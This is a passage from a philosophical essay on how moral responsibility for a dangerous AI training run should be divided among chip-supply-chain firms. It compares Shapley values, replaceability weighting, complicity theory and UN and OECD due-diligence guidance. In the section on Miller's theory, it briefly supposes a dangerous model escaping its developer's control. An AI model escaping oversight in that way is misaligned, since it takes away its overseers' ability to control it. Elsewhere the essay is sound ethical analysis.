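When contributions differ, the shares can be unequal, as in an example from Mu and Najib. Two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would have crashed only if both failed, which has a probability of 0.12. The calculation gives the first car 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its braking would have been more reliable. The shares add up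 to 0.88 because the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable, just as suppliers of a training run divide only the risk that the run adds. The next answer, weighting by replaceability, relies on a similar difference between suppliers.

### Shares as a guide to decisions

Sempere defends the Shapley value on practical grounds. In one example, saving a life requires a charity that distributes anti-malaria nets, the evaluator GiveWell to research it, the philosopher Peter Singer to popularize it and a donor to give $5,000. If each counts the full effect, each gets credit for saving one life, whereas the Shapley value credits each with a quarter of a life. If the other three also spent $5,000 each, all four could claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000, because somebody would have to pay for all four steps. The Shapley value gives the correct cost of $20,000 per life,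 since each $5,000 is credited with only a quarter of a life.

Sempere also argues that groups choose worse projects when every member counts the full effect. For example, twenty people could either work together on a project that needs all of them and produces 100 units of benefit, or work separately on projects that produce 10 units each. If each person counts the full effect, they all compare 100 with 10, join the common project and produce 100 units. If they use the Shapley value instead, each compares a share of 5 with 10, so they work separately and produce 200.

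The example resembles that of the four rescuers who could each save fifty people elsewhere, and it has the same limit. A commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* objects that Shapley values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are already settled. The post, which recommends Shapley values to charitable funders, partly answers this objection. Large funders deal with each other repeatedly and respond to each other's choices, so their decisions are rarely final. The same is probably true of chip suppliers, which trade with each other for years.

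The Shapley value can also do better than simple division, because Sempere includes what people could achieve elsewhere. Under simple division, Parfit's volunteer leaves to save fifty people while a hundred miners die. Under the Shapley value, the volunteer adds 50 lives in the three quarters of possible joining orders where someone else joins later, and 100 when joining last. The average is 62.5, which is more than 50, so the volunteer correctly stays. But the other three rescuers then get 12.5 each, although the rescue needs all four, because the shares become unequal when one contributor has a valuable alternative.

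Sempere goes further, claiming that people who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together achieve the most good. An exchange in the comments on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* considers three teams that can each spend 2 units for a 50 percent chance of finding a solution worth 8, where one success is enough. If one team tries, the expected gain is 4 − 2 = 2. If all three try, it is 7 − 6 = 1. Each team's equal share of that gain is a third of a unit, which is better than nothing, so all three go ahead and together do worse than one team would have done. These teams are substitutes for one another, unlike the four suppliers, but the example undermines Sempere's general claim.

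The main lesson for the suppliers is to treat benefits and harms alike. Suppose a run adds 100 expected deaths, and each of the four suppliers would use its profit from the run to save 40 lives. A supplier that weighs all 100 deaths against the 40 lives it would save will refuse to sell, although the four together would save 160. If it counts only its share of 25 deaths, it will sell, which is the better result. But it would also sell if it compared all 100 deaths with all 160 lives saved. The example therefore doesn't favor shares over totals, because the mistake is to count everyone's harm and only one's own good.

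### Seven firms instead of four

A quarter is the right share only if there are exactly four contributors. ASML, for one, depends on Carl Zeiss SMT, which a longform.social commentary on ASML's annual report identifies as the sole supplier of optics for ASML's machines. The commentary quotes ASML's warning that without enough capacity at Zeiss, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business." This makes Zeiss as strong a candidate for an indispensable contributor as ASML.

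The German company Trumpf supplies the lasers that turn tin droplets into a source of EUV light. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML depends significantly on Zeiss and Trumpf to increase its production. Needing a supplier to grow is not quite the same as needing it to operate, but an EUV machine produces no light without a laser. Chip designers, in turn, depend on specialized software, because nobody could arrange hundreds of billions of transistors by hand. Suppose that only one vendor's software would work.

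There are then seven indispensable firms, and an equal share is 1/7, or about 14 percent. TSMC's share has fallen by more than two fifths, although its conduct is unchanged. Seven is also a low count. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers in total. ASML could presumably replace most of them, but if even a hundred were indispensable, adding them to the original four firms would bring each share below 1 percent.

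Mergers distort the shares just as splitting a company does. If seven firms share responsibility equally, ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf together bear three sevenths of it, or 43 percent. If ASML bought the other two, there would be five firms, and the merged company would bear only 20 percent. TSMC's share would rise from 14 to 20 percent, even though it had no part in the merger.

Sempere found the same effect in an example about vaccination. A government in India vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one eleventh, or about 45,000, for sending the same reminders.

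The proof that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying its axioms does not help, because it takes the list of contributors as given. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the value indisputably correct but concedes in a footnote that someone must first decide whether to divide credit among groups or individuals. Kaiserman's measure similarly depends on which causes are counted. In one of his examples, a driver's drunkenness contributes perhaps 0.6 to a crash if the only other cause is a rainstorm, but much less if the design of the tires and the slope of the road also count as causes. It may be clear enough which facts count as causes of a crash, but it isn't clear whether Zeiss counts as a contributor, since its optics are as routine a part of ASML's business as ASML's machines are of TSMC's.

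### Attempts to fix the count

One way to shorten the list is to count only wrongdoers. A refiner that doesn't know where its gallium goes would drop out, as it should. But Zeiss and Trumpf may know as much about AI as ASML does, so the list would not shrink back to four. Each firm's share would also depend on what other firms know. Suppose Trumpf's managers, alone among the seven firms, have no idea that their lasers help to make AI chips. The other six firms then bear a sixth each. If somebody tells Trumpf's managers and they keep selling, TSMC's share drops to a seventh. Kaiserman can avoid this by assigning an innocent contributor's share to nobody, but then excluding innocent firms doesn't change the others' shares, and TSMC still has a seventh.

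Counting stages of production instead of firms would at least make mergers irrelevant, but stages have no natural boundaries. TSMC both makes the logic dies and packages the finished module, so if packaging is a stage, there are five stages and TSMC bears 40 percent. Lithography could also count as two stages, because it serves both logic and memory, and heise online reports that ASML earns about half its revenue from each.

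A more careful version gives a quarter to each of the four original inputs and then divides that quarter equally among the firms behind it. ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf would bear a twelfth each, the designer and its software vendor an eighth each, and TSMC and the memory maker a quarter each. This has the advantage that identifying another optics or laser supplier does not change TSMC's share. But ASML now bears a third as much as TSMC, although the run needs both equally. The original argument for equal shares was that there is no reason to assign one indispensable contributor more responsibility than another.

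Each method of counting gives different results for ASML, Zeiss and TSMC:

| Method of counting | ASML | Zeiss | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms | 25% | none | 25% |
| Seven firms | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Five stages, with packaging separate | 20% | none | 40% |
| A quarter for each input, divided among its firms | 8% | 8% | 25% |

Grouping firms by who decides is the most promising method, because responsibility belongs to people who make choices. A company's departments count as one contributor if one board controls them all. This explains why TSMC's factories should not be counted separately, and why a real merger might change the list. But Zeiss and Trumpf have their own managers, who can refuse to sell, so this method again gives seven contributors.

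The method could instead count only those who decide whether products go to AI. Zeiss would drop out, because it sells optics to ASML and has no say over which chips the machines print. ASML would drop out for much the same reason, since it sells machines to chipmakers that use them for phones as well as accelerators. That would leave TSMC, the designer and the memory maker with a third of the responsibility each. Someone might accept this result, but it rests on who has power over the use of the hardware rather than on the fact that the run needed every input.

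A defender of equal shares could claim only that indispensable suppliers are equally responsible, without settling how many there are. This claim is much safer, because ASML and TSMC would be equally responsible whether the list has four firms or seven. But they would also be equally responsible if each were fully responsible, so a defender who claims only this no longer disagrees with Zimmerman.

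## The case for weighting by how hard a contributor is to replace

Equal shares make sense if the four suppliers are equally indispensable, but a training run may depend on some more than others. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chipmakers could not buy them elsewhere. If SK hynix stopped selling HBM, its customers could at least try Samsung and Micron. ASML seems more responsible for the run than SK hynix, because ASML's refusal would have stopped it and SK hynix's might not have.

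One way to turn this thought into shares is to weight each supplier by the probability that nobody would have replaced it:

share of i = (1 − rᵢ) / sum of (1 − rⱼ) over all the suppliers j

Here rᵢ is the replaceability of supplier i. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody could replace ASML or TSMC, but that the designer and the memory maker each have a 90 percent chance that a rival would replace them. The weights are then 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2.2. ASML and TSMC bear about 45 percent each, and the designer and the memory maker about 5 percent each. If nobody could replace any of the four, all the weights would be 1 and each supplier would bear a quarter again.

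Nobody seems to have proposed this weighting for chip suppliers, but writers on complicity (contributing to a wrong someone else commits) have worked out a similar idea in some detail.

### Essentiality and centrality

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, grade how deeply people are involved in other people's wrongdoing. One of their main cases is the aid organizations that worked in the Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. In a dangerous training run, the developer would be the principal wrongdoer and the hardware suppliers would be contributors.

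They call a contribution definitely essential if the wrong cannot happen without it, however the wrong is carried out. A contribution is potentially essential if only some ways of carrying out the wrong need it. Their example of a potentially essential contributor is a back-up assassin, whose shot matters only if the first assassin's gun jams. The only maker of EUV machines is definitely essential to a run at today's scale, whereas one of several interchangeable memory makers is only potentially essential.

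Centrality turns this distinction into a matter of degree:

centrality = total probability of the ways that need this act / total probability of all the ways

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a run uses one designer's chips when no rival has any to offer, a 60 percent chance that it uses them although a rival could have supplied similar ones, and a 20 percent chance that it uses a rival's chips instead. In the remaining 10 percent of cases there is no run. The run needs this designer only when no rival has chips, so the designer's centrality is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the run needs ASML's machines in every case, ASML's centrality is 0.9/0.9, or 1. (Lepora and Goodin also want centrality to reflect the size of a contribution, which this ratio does not capture.)

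They judge centrality by what the contributor could and should have expected at the time of acting. They argue that morality is supposed to tell people what to do, and nobody can act on facts that emerge only later. Suppose TSMC sells wafers when there is a 30 percent chance that another manufacturer could have made them. TSMC's centrality is 0.7, and it stays 0.7 even if the other manufacturer's process later turns out to be useless. Under the but-for test, applied afterward, TSMC would count as strictly necessary.

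Judging in advance is harder for ASML than for a memory maker. ASML's machines work for decades, so the company would have to estimate how likely a competitor is to appear in that time.

Lepora and Goodin also apply potential essentiality to a firing squad of four marksmen whose bullets strike the victim's heart together. None of them made a difference, but any one of them would have if the other three guns had jammed. This establishes that each marksman contributed. But if each gun independently jams once in a hundred times, the other three all jam once in a million times, so each marksman's centrality is about one in a million, which is far too low to match the blame most people would assign him.

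The book can also treat the contributors in some cases like this as co-principals, people whose acts together make up the wrong and who do wrong themselves instead of merely contributing to it. Lepora and Goodin suggest this for the pilots who firebombed Dresden. It is less plausible for the hardware suppliers, because making memory chips is not part of the act of training a model. If a replaceable memory maker deserves blame under this framework, it must be mainly for its contribution.

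### From centrality to blame

Centrality is one of several ingredients in Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets it out in symbols, which in words come to this:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the principal wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what it was contributing to. Shared purpose is how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. The contribution factor includes centrality, closeness to the wrong, how reversible the contribution is, and a few other features.

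Suppose all four suppliers know equally much and only want to sell their products. They then don't share the developer's purpose, and only the contribution factor can distinguish them. If the badness of the run is 100, each supplier's responsibility is 1, and centrality stands in for the whole contribution factor, then ASML, with a centrality of 1, has a blame of 100, and the designer, with a centrality of 0.11, has a blame of about 11.

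TSMC's blame is also 100 if nobody can replace it. The formula does not divide blame among suppliers, so two indispensable suppliers can both receive the maximum. Zimmerman would similarly hold each of them fully responsible. Turning centrality into shares requires another step, such as dividing each supplier's figure by the sum of all the figures. Lepora and Goodin's framework can therefore support the claim that replaceable suppliers are less to blame without supporting the claim that there is a fixed total of blame to divide.

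The contribution factor also has parts other than centrality that matter here. Lepora and Goodin think a contribution counts for less when many chance events and other people's choices still lie between it and the wrong. After ASML sells a machine, a chipmaker has to get it working, a designer has to order chips and a developer has to decide to train a dangerous model. TSMC's packaging of a finished accelerator comes much later, so TSMC may contribute more than ASML even if both have a centrality of 1. But Lepora and Goodin also give extra weight to contributions that are hard to reverse, and supplying a lithography machine that can print chips for decades seems to be one. It is unclear how these two considerations balance out. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, praises the book but calls the framework "a bit clunky," which fits the difficulty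 of applying it to these suppliers.

The formula does deal well with cases where the principal wrongdoer has an excuse, because it bases a contributor's blame on how bad the wrong is, not on how blameworthy the principal wrongdoer is. In an example that Lepora and Goodin use, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim commits the killing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, if a developer had a good excuse for a dangerous training run, a supplier that knew better could still deserve a great deal of blame.

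### Why campaigners choose ASML

Activists who want to stop frontier training have also considered replaceability. On December 13, 2025, about 25 people gathered in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence. The organizer, PauseAI (2025), said it chose ASML because "no other company can currently replicate what ASML does."

PauseAI wants the government to require that ASML sell only to customers who make a binding commitment to a moratorium on superintelligence and submit to checks by an independent commission. These customers would have to demand the same from the businesses they sell to, so TSMC would have to impose the terms on chip designers, and the designers on AI developers. A designer that tried to impose such terms alone might lose its customers to another designer, but ASML's customers could not buy EUV machines from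 anyone else.

Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a similar proposal in an opinion piece for the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. They proposed that only organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely, peacefully and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's most advanced machines. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), an editor at the trade magazine Bits&Chips, responded in July 2026 with *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*. He shared their concerns about AI but thought that only international agreements could contain it.

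AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race* summarizes an opinion piece that calls for an EU export ban on ASML's machines to force a pause. AInauten adds that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programs in China and the United States.

According to AllMind's *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, the AI professor David Krueger named both TSMC and ASML as critical points in a call to stop making advanced AI chips. Weighting by replaceability would also suggest focusing on both companies if neither has a substitute.

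### Eight firms in random order

The Shapley value can also account for substitutes. Sempere gives the example of an organization with one job to fill and three equally good applicants. The organization and any one applicant are enough to get the work done. If the four arrive in random order, the organization's arrival makes the work possible unless it comes first, which happens a quarter of the time. Its share is therefore 75 percent, and each applicant's is about 8.3 percent.

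The same method works for an illustrative supply chain of eight firms, with one lithography supplier, one fabricator, three interchangeable designers and three interchangeable memory makers. All eight sell to the same developer, but one firm at each stage would be enough for the run. If the firms join one at a time, a firm's share is the fraction of all possible sequences in which its arrival completes the chain.

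The lithography supplier completes the chain if it arrives after the fabricator, after at least one designer and after at least one memory maker. It arrives after the fabricator in half of all orders, but some of these orders do not count because no designer has arrived yet. Among the lithography supplier, the fabricator and the three designers, this requires the fabricator to come first and the lithography supplier second, which has a probability of 1/5 × 1/4, or 1/20. Another 1/20 of the orders do not count because no memory maker has arrived. Subtracting both fractions removes twice the orders in which neither a designer nor a memory maker has arrived. In those orders the fabricator comes first and the lithography supplier second among all eight firms, which has a probability of 1/8 × 1/7, or 1/56. Adding this back gives

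share of the lithography supplier = 1/2 − 1/20 − 1/20 + 1/56 = 117/280, or 41.8 percent

The fabricator has the same share as the lithography supplier because it is just as necessary. Together they have 234/280, which leaves 46/280 for the other six firms, so each designer and each memory maker gets 23/840, or 2.7 percent. Of the 40,320 orders in which the eight firms can join, the lithography supplier completes the chain in 16,848 and each designer in only 1,104.

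Now suppose there are three interchangeable fabricators instead of one. The lithography supplier completes the chain unless at least one of the other three stages is still empty when it arrives. It comes before all three firms at any one stage with a probability of 1/4, before all six firms at any two stages with a probability of 1/7, and before all nine other firms with a probability of 1/10. There are three stages and three ways to pair them, so

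share of the lithography supplier = 1 − 3/4 + 3/7 − 1/10 = 81/140, or 57.9 percent

The nine other firms divide the rest equally and get 59/1260, or 4.7 percent, each. The same method gives the shares for other numbers of firms:

| Firms in the example | Lithography supplier | Each fabricator | Each designer or memory maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fabricator | 41.8% | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| Two fabricators | 53.2% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
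| Three fabricators | 57.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Three firms at every stage, including lithography | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

These shares reflect a company's ability to stop the run, which equal division ignores. With one fabricator, the three designers together bear 8.2 percent of the responsibility. If they merged, the merged company would bear 31.7 percent, because it could then stop the run by refusing to sell. A merger that creates a veto plausibly ought to increase a company's responsibility. Dividing responsibility equally among the firms would instead reduce the designers' combined share from three eighths to one sixth.

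But the calculation covers only firms that take part. Suppose only one designer and one memory maker sell to the developer, though their rivals are ready to do so. If the rivals do not count as contributors, the Shapley value gives each of the four remaining firms a quarter, and replaceability has no effect. If the rivals do count, they receive shares of responsibility for a run to which they supplied nothing. Weighting each supplier directly by the chance that nobody would replace it avoids this problem, because it accounts for the idle rivals without blaming them.

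### Shares that depend on other firms

In the example, the lithography supplier's share rises from 41.8 to 57.9 percent when two more fabricators enter the market, even though it has sold no more machines for this run and learned nothing new about the danger. Each designer's share also rises, from 2.7 to 4.7 percent.

Responsibility can sometimes reasonably depend on what others do. Leaving a door unlocked, for example, is worse if the building has no other door. But a defender of weighting who relies on this has to show that the new fabricators made the lithography supplier's conduct matter more, and they didn't. Its refusal would stop the run whether there is one fabricator or three, and a single designer's refusal would change nothing in either case. The extra responsibility comes entirely from the fabricators' falling shares, because Shapley shares must add up to the same total.

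Lepora and Goodin's measure does better here, because the lithography supplier's centrality stays at 1 and only the original fabricator's falls. If replaceability matters because it reflects what a firm's refusal would achieve, centrality is probably a better measure than Shapley shares, but using it means giving up the idea that responsibility adds up to 100 percent.

Both measures create a perverse incentive, because a firm can reduce its share of the blame by helping a rival learn to do the same work. If the sole fabricator helps one rival master its process, for example by licensing its methods and training the rival's engineers, its own share falls from 41.8 to 11.4 percent, even if it goes on selling as before. The run would also be harder to stop, because a government would have to restrict two fabricators instead of one.

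The best reply is that the fabricator is separately responsible for the consequences of helping a rival. If it knew that a second source would make dangerous training harder to prevent, it contributed to that as well. But this reply works only when the fabricator arranges the help, not when the rival succeeds on its own or receives a subsidy from a government that wants cheaper chips. In those cases, the weighting still reduces the fabricator's responsibility for its later sales, even though its conduct is no better.

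When every stage is competitive, each firm's share of the responsibility shrinks as more firms enter. With three firms at each of the four stages, each firm bears 8.3 percent, and with ten it bears 2.5 percent. The shares still add up to 100 percent, but each firm can say that its own part is small.

Centrality also lets the total shrink. If every firm has rivals that would certainly replace it, every firm has a centrality of 0, and the formula for weighted shares is undefined because it divides 0 by 0. Forty firms could knowingly equip a catastrophic training run, and on this measure none of them would have contributed to it. Sempere describes a similar case in which ten people each copy and release a harmful AI model, and the damage is complete as soon as one of them has done so. None of the ten makes a difference alone. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm, so it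 at least accounts for all of it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A replaceable supplier could argue in its defense that refusing would have changed nothing. Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, reasoning that someone else would take it otherwise.

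Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit steals one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet the villagers lose just as much food. Glover thinks that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

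A memory maker is hard to replace if its rivals cannot easily expand. Suppose it provides a third of the HBM for frontier training, and its rivals could make up half of the loss. Its withdrawal would then reduce the supply by a sixth. Training would continue with the other makers' memory, but at a smaller scale, so the withdrawal would make a difference. People who say "someone else will" often overstate how much others would replace, how soon, and how cheaply.

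The case is harder when a rival really would supply everything. Glover contrasts the scientist's reasoning with a principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should not take part in evil even if it will come into the world anyway. On this principle, a designer should refuse to equip a wrongful run even when two others are eager to take the order. But the designer would also have to refuse when the replacement would sell with fewer safeguards, which would make the result worse. The principle is more attractive as a tie-breaker when refusing and selling would lead to equally good results.

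Glover also points to the indirect effects of refusing. A designer that refuses publicly may encourage engineers elsewhere to object, or make it easier for a competitor to refuse too. These effects are hard to measure, and a firm that wants to sell has an incentive to assume they are zero.

Designer A excuses its sale by saying that B would have sold the chips instead, B says the same about C, and C says the same about A. Each may be right, but if all three refused, the run would fail. A's excuse also depends on B and C being willing to do wrong, so if they became more scrupulous, A would become more blameworthy for the same sale. It is hard to see why having unscrupulous competitors should make a company less blameworthy.

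Governments use the same argument. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, says that the main arguments for racing toward AI supremacy come down to the claim that if we don't build it, somebody else will. He answers that no superpower could use the resulting weapons without bringing down the world order, so the fear of leaving them to others is misplaced. He denies that the race offers anything worth having, but does not dispute the logic of the excuse.

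### Blame or leverage

Replaceability is useful for deciding whom to pressure, because anyone who can persuade only one firm to withdraw should choose one whose withdrawal would matter. Before the protest, PauseAI's newsletter *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* noted that the chip supply chain stalls without ASML, which gives ASML and the Dutch government a "unique opportunity" to slow the race. This is a claim about their ability to change the outcome. It does not imply that ASML has behaved worse than TSMC or Nvidia.

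A party can have leverage over AI hardware without sharing a supplier's blame for how it is used. The Dutch government makes no lithography machines, but it can stop their export. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, a forum post, points out that the EU could also block the optics that Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The US government may have even more leverage. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban sales and servicing of advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, US controls would extend to any machine with even one American component, which covers nearly everything ASML builds. If leverage were the same as blame, the US government would be about as much to blame for a dangerous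 run as ASML. A government that fails to prevent a wrong may well deserve blame, but not in the way that a company does for supplying the hardware.

A firm can also be to blame without having any leverage. If three designers all knowingly sell chips for a wrongful run, none of them could have stopped it alone, but that doesn't make their conduct acceptable. It would be strange to praise their ethics because the market was competitive.

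Leverage and blame also differ in how they change over time. Leverage depends on what a refusal would achieve from now on, so ASML has limited leverage over chips that will come from machines it has already sold. It has some through maintenance and repairs, and PauseAI says ASML has installed remote shutdown capabilities. But whatever blame ASML deserves for selling those machines does not fade as its control over them weakens. Likewise, if a competitor appears in 2035, ASML will lose leverage then, but it will be no less to blame for what it did in 2026.

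A supplier's refusal can also help a replacement emerge. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Still, the point is reasonable, and it means that how replaceable a supplier is depends on the period considered. The probability that someone replaces ASML within a year may be close to 0, while the probability within fifteen years could be much higher and could rise because ASML refused. The shorter period matters more to someone who wants to delay a dangerous run, but a refusal that merely starts a competitor may achieve little for someone who wants to prevent such runs permanently.

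Replaceability still matters to blame, because a supplier that knew it could prevent a catastrophe ignored a stronger reason than one with good grounds to expect a replacement. The effect on blame depends on how replaceable the firm believed it was, or should have believed it was, when it sold. A designer that thought it was irreplaceable and sold anyway is no less blameworthy because a rival it had never heard of could have replaced it.

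But even the designer with good grounds had a reason not to take part in a serious wrong, and that reason remains when another firm is ready to take its place. The most defensible weighting would therefore assign substantial blame to every firm that knowingly equips the run, and more to those that could have stopped it. Other things being equal, ASML would still be more to blame than a replaceable designer, but the gap would be much smaller than 41.8 versus 2.7 percent.

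## The case for dividing by knowledge, power and benefit

A chip designer cannot stop a training run by refusing to sell if two rivals are eager to supply the chips instead. But it may know which developer is buying its chips and what the developer plans to do with them, while ASML knows only which chipmaker has bought a machine. The designer may also earn much more from the run than ASML does. Weighting responsibility by replaceability ignores both differences. An alternative is to treat necessity as making a firm only a candidate for responsibility, and to base its share on what it knew, what it could change and what it gained. This approach drops the assumption that all four suppliers know the same amount.

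The main theories that divide responsibility by knowledge, power and benefit concern poverty, sweatshops and human rights, and hardly anyone has applied them to chip suppliers' part in catastrophic risk. They are also mostly about duties to put things right, which differ from shares of blame.

### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young discusses clothes made in sweatshops. Retailers buy them through long chains of firms, and the American department store Nordstrom alone had over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors. Factory owners who break labor laws are guilty of wrongdoing, but closing one factory achieves little if two more open elsewhere. Shoppers and retailers help keep the system going, though nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular purchase.

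Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people blame whoever caused the harm through a voluntary and informed act. Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have only followed accepted rules. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can fulfill it only by acting together.

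Young's model suits the chip industry in some ways. Selling machines to chipmakers and chips to data centers is normal business, which she wants people to question. She also warns that people who feel accused look for someone else to blame, which would be easy for four suppliers that can each blame the other three.

But the suppliers are not much like shoppers. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, note that Young reserves liability for those without whose acts the harm would not have occurred, or would have been smaller. They think this test is too strict, but a jointly necessary supplier meets it anyway, and a supplier that nobody can replace could stop the run on its own. Young's reasons for setting blame aside are therefore weak for ASML and TSMC. They are stronger for a replaceable designer, which would have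 to persuade its rivals to join it. Young also meant her model to supplement liability, so blaming TSMC is consistent with asking it to help change the industry.

People can share responsibility unequally. Young mentions power as one source of differences, and the longer 2006 version of her article begins to set out how people should reason about their own part. Her posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), develops the theory further and, according to Orange Pill Wiki's page on it, assigns duties based on power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

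Power is the ability to influence the process. Privilege is how much someone gains from it, since those who gain more can usually change with less hardship. Interest is a stake in ending the injustice, which is why Young thinks even victims have some responsibility. Collective ability is the capacity to act through an existing organization, such as a union or a trade association. Young's list does not include knowledge, presumably because she treats it as a condition for blame.

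The four suppliers differ little in their interests. All want to sell their products, and the people who run them would be exposed to a catastrophe like everyone else.

### Miller's connections

The philosopher David Miller calls a special obligation to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". His connection theory, set out in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), is an account of who has this obligation. In the version in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), six connections can create it. Someone may have caused the situation, be morally to blame for it, or have produced it in a way that makes it fair for them to bear the consequences even without blame. They may also have benefited from it, be able to help, or belong to the same community as the victims. No connection automatically takes priority, so when they point to different people, one has to judge which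 is strongest.

Suppose a dangerous model has escaped its developer's control. TSMC helped to cause the situation, the chip designer gained the most from it, and a cloud company that had no part in the training run is best placed to shut the model down. Miller's theory can assign the job to the cloud company because it is the most capable. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that those who caused a harm and are to blame for it may then avoid having to remedy it. A defender of Miller could reply that the cloud company should act first and recover its costs from TSMC and the chip designer. This is sensible, but it requires ranking the firms by capacity to decide who acts and again by fault to decide who pays.

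The theory also needs adjusting before it can apply to catastrophic risk. Brooks quotes Miller's premise that it is "morally intolerable if (remediable) suffering and deprivation are allowed to continue," but nobody can remedy a catastrophe for the people it kills. The theory is more useful if we treat the risk itself as the bad situation, since somebody can still reduce it. Capacity then matters a great deal, because an apology or a payment from a blameworthy firm does not make a training run safer.

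### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a more practical scheme. A company that causes a harm should stop causing it. A company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. If a company has done neither, but a business relationship directly links its products to the harm, it should still try to prevent or reduce the harm. Only companies that cause or contribute to a harm are expected to provide a remedy.

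Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. In a 2012 guide to the principles, the United Nations lists sources of leverage such as contract terms, the promise of future business and the ability to involve a government. A firm without leverage should try to gain some, for example by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

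The difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters for the four suppliers. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, defines contributing more precisely in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. A company contributes if its activities combine with those of others to cause the harm, or if they facilitate or encourage someone else's harmful act. The contribution must also be more than minor or trivial. Jointly necessary inputs seem to fit this definition almost perfectly.

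But the OECD's examples also depend on what the seller could foresee. In one, a company sells software for monitoring workers to a business with a record of unlawful union-busting, and so contributes to the abuse that follows. The company also provides the software to a university for a productivity study. When the university secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, the company has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect this. By the same reasoning, a designer contributes to a dangerous run if it sells chips to a developer that it knows is planning one. ASML might only be linked to the run, since its machine could print chips for many customers, for phones as well as accelerators.

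ASML could not rely on this indefinitely. The OECD says that a company only linked to a harm may come to contribute to it if it continues the relationship and does nothing to reduce the risk.

### "Crucial" relationships

The commentary on Principle 19 calls a business relationship "crucial" if it provides a company with something essential that has no reasonable alternative source. Suppose a chip designer discovers that the only fabricator able to make its chips is mistreating workers. The designer may stay for a time, but it must be able to show that it keeps trying to improve the workers' treatment, and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying. The worse the abuse, the less time it can wait for change before deciding whether to leave.

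In the case of a dangerous training run, the wrongdoer is the developer, the customer at the end of the chain. The developer provides money, not an essential component that TSMC can't get elsewhere. TSMC may depend heavily on income from AI, but on the commentary's definition this would not make the relationship crucial. When a supplier is hard to replace, a buyer therefore has some reason to stay with it even if it is harmful, while the supplier has leverage over a harmful buyer.

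### Which hardware suppliers the OECD covers

The OECD's guidance is voluntary, but the OECD says that all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it. The guidance lists semiconductor manufacturers and distributors among the suppliers of inputs for AI. It clearly covers TSMC and the memory makers, and it should also cover a designer that sells chips. Google designs accelerators and trains models, so it also has the duties of a developer.

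It is less clear whether the guidance covers ASML. The guidance includes "other hardware manufacturers" but leaves hardware supply chains, including mining and component manufacturing, to separate OECD guidance. A lithography machine is hardware, but it is used to make chips and is not itself an input to an AI system, so either reading seems possible.

The guidance also leaves open which risks a company must look for. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes it for failing to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The OECD avoided a fixed list so that the text would not go out of date, so a memory maker can't learn from the guidance whether catastrophic risk from frontier training should be a priority.

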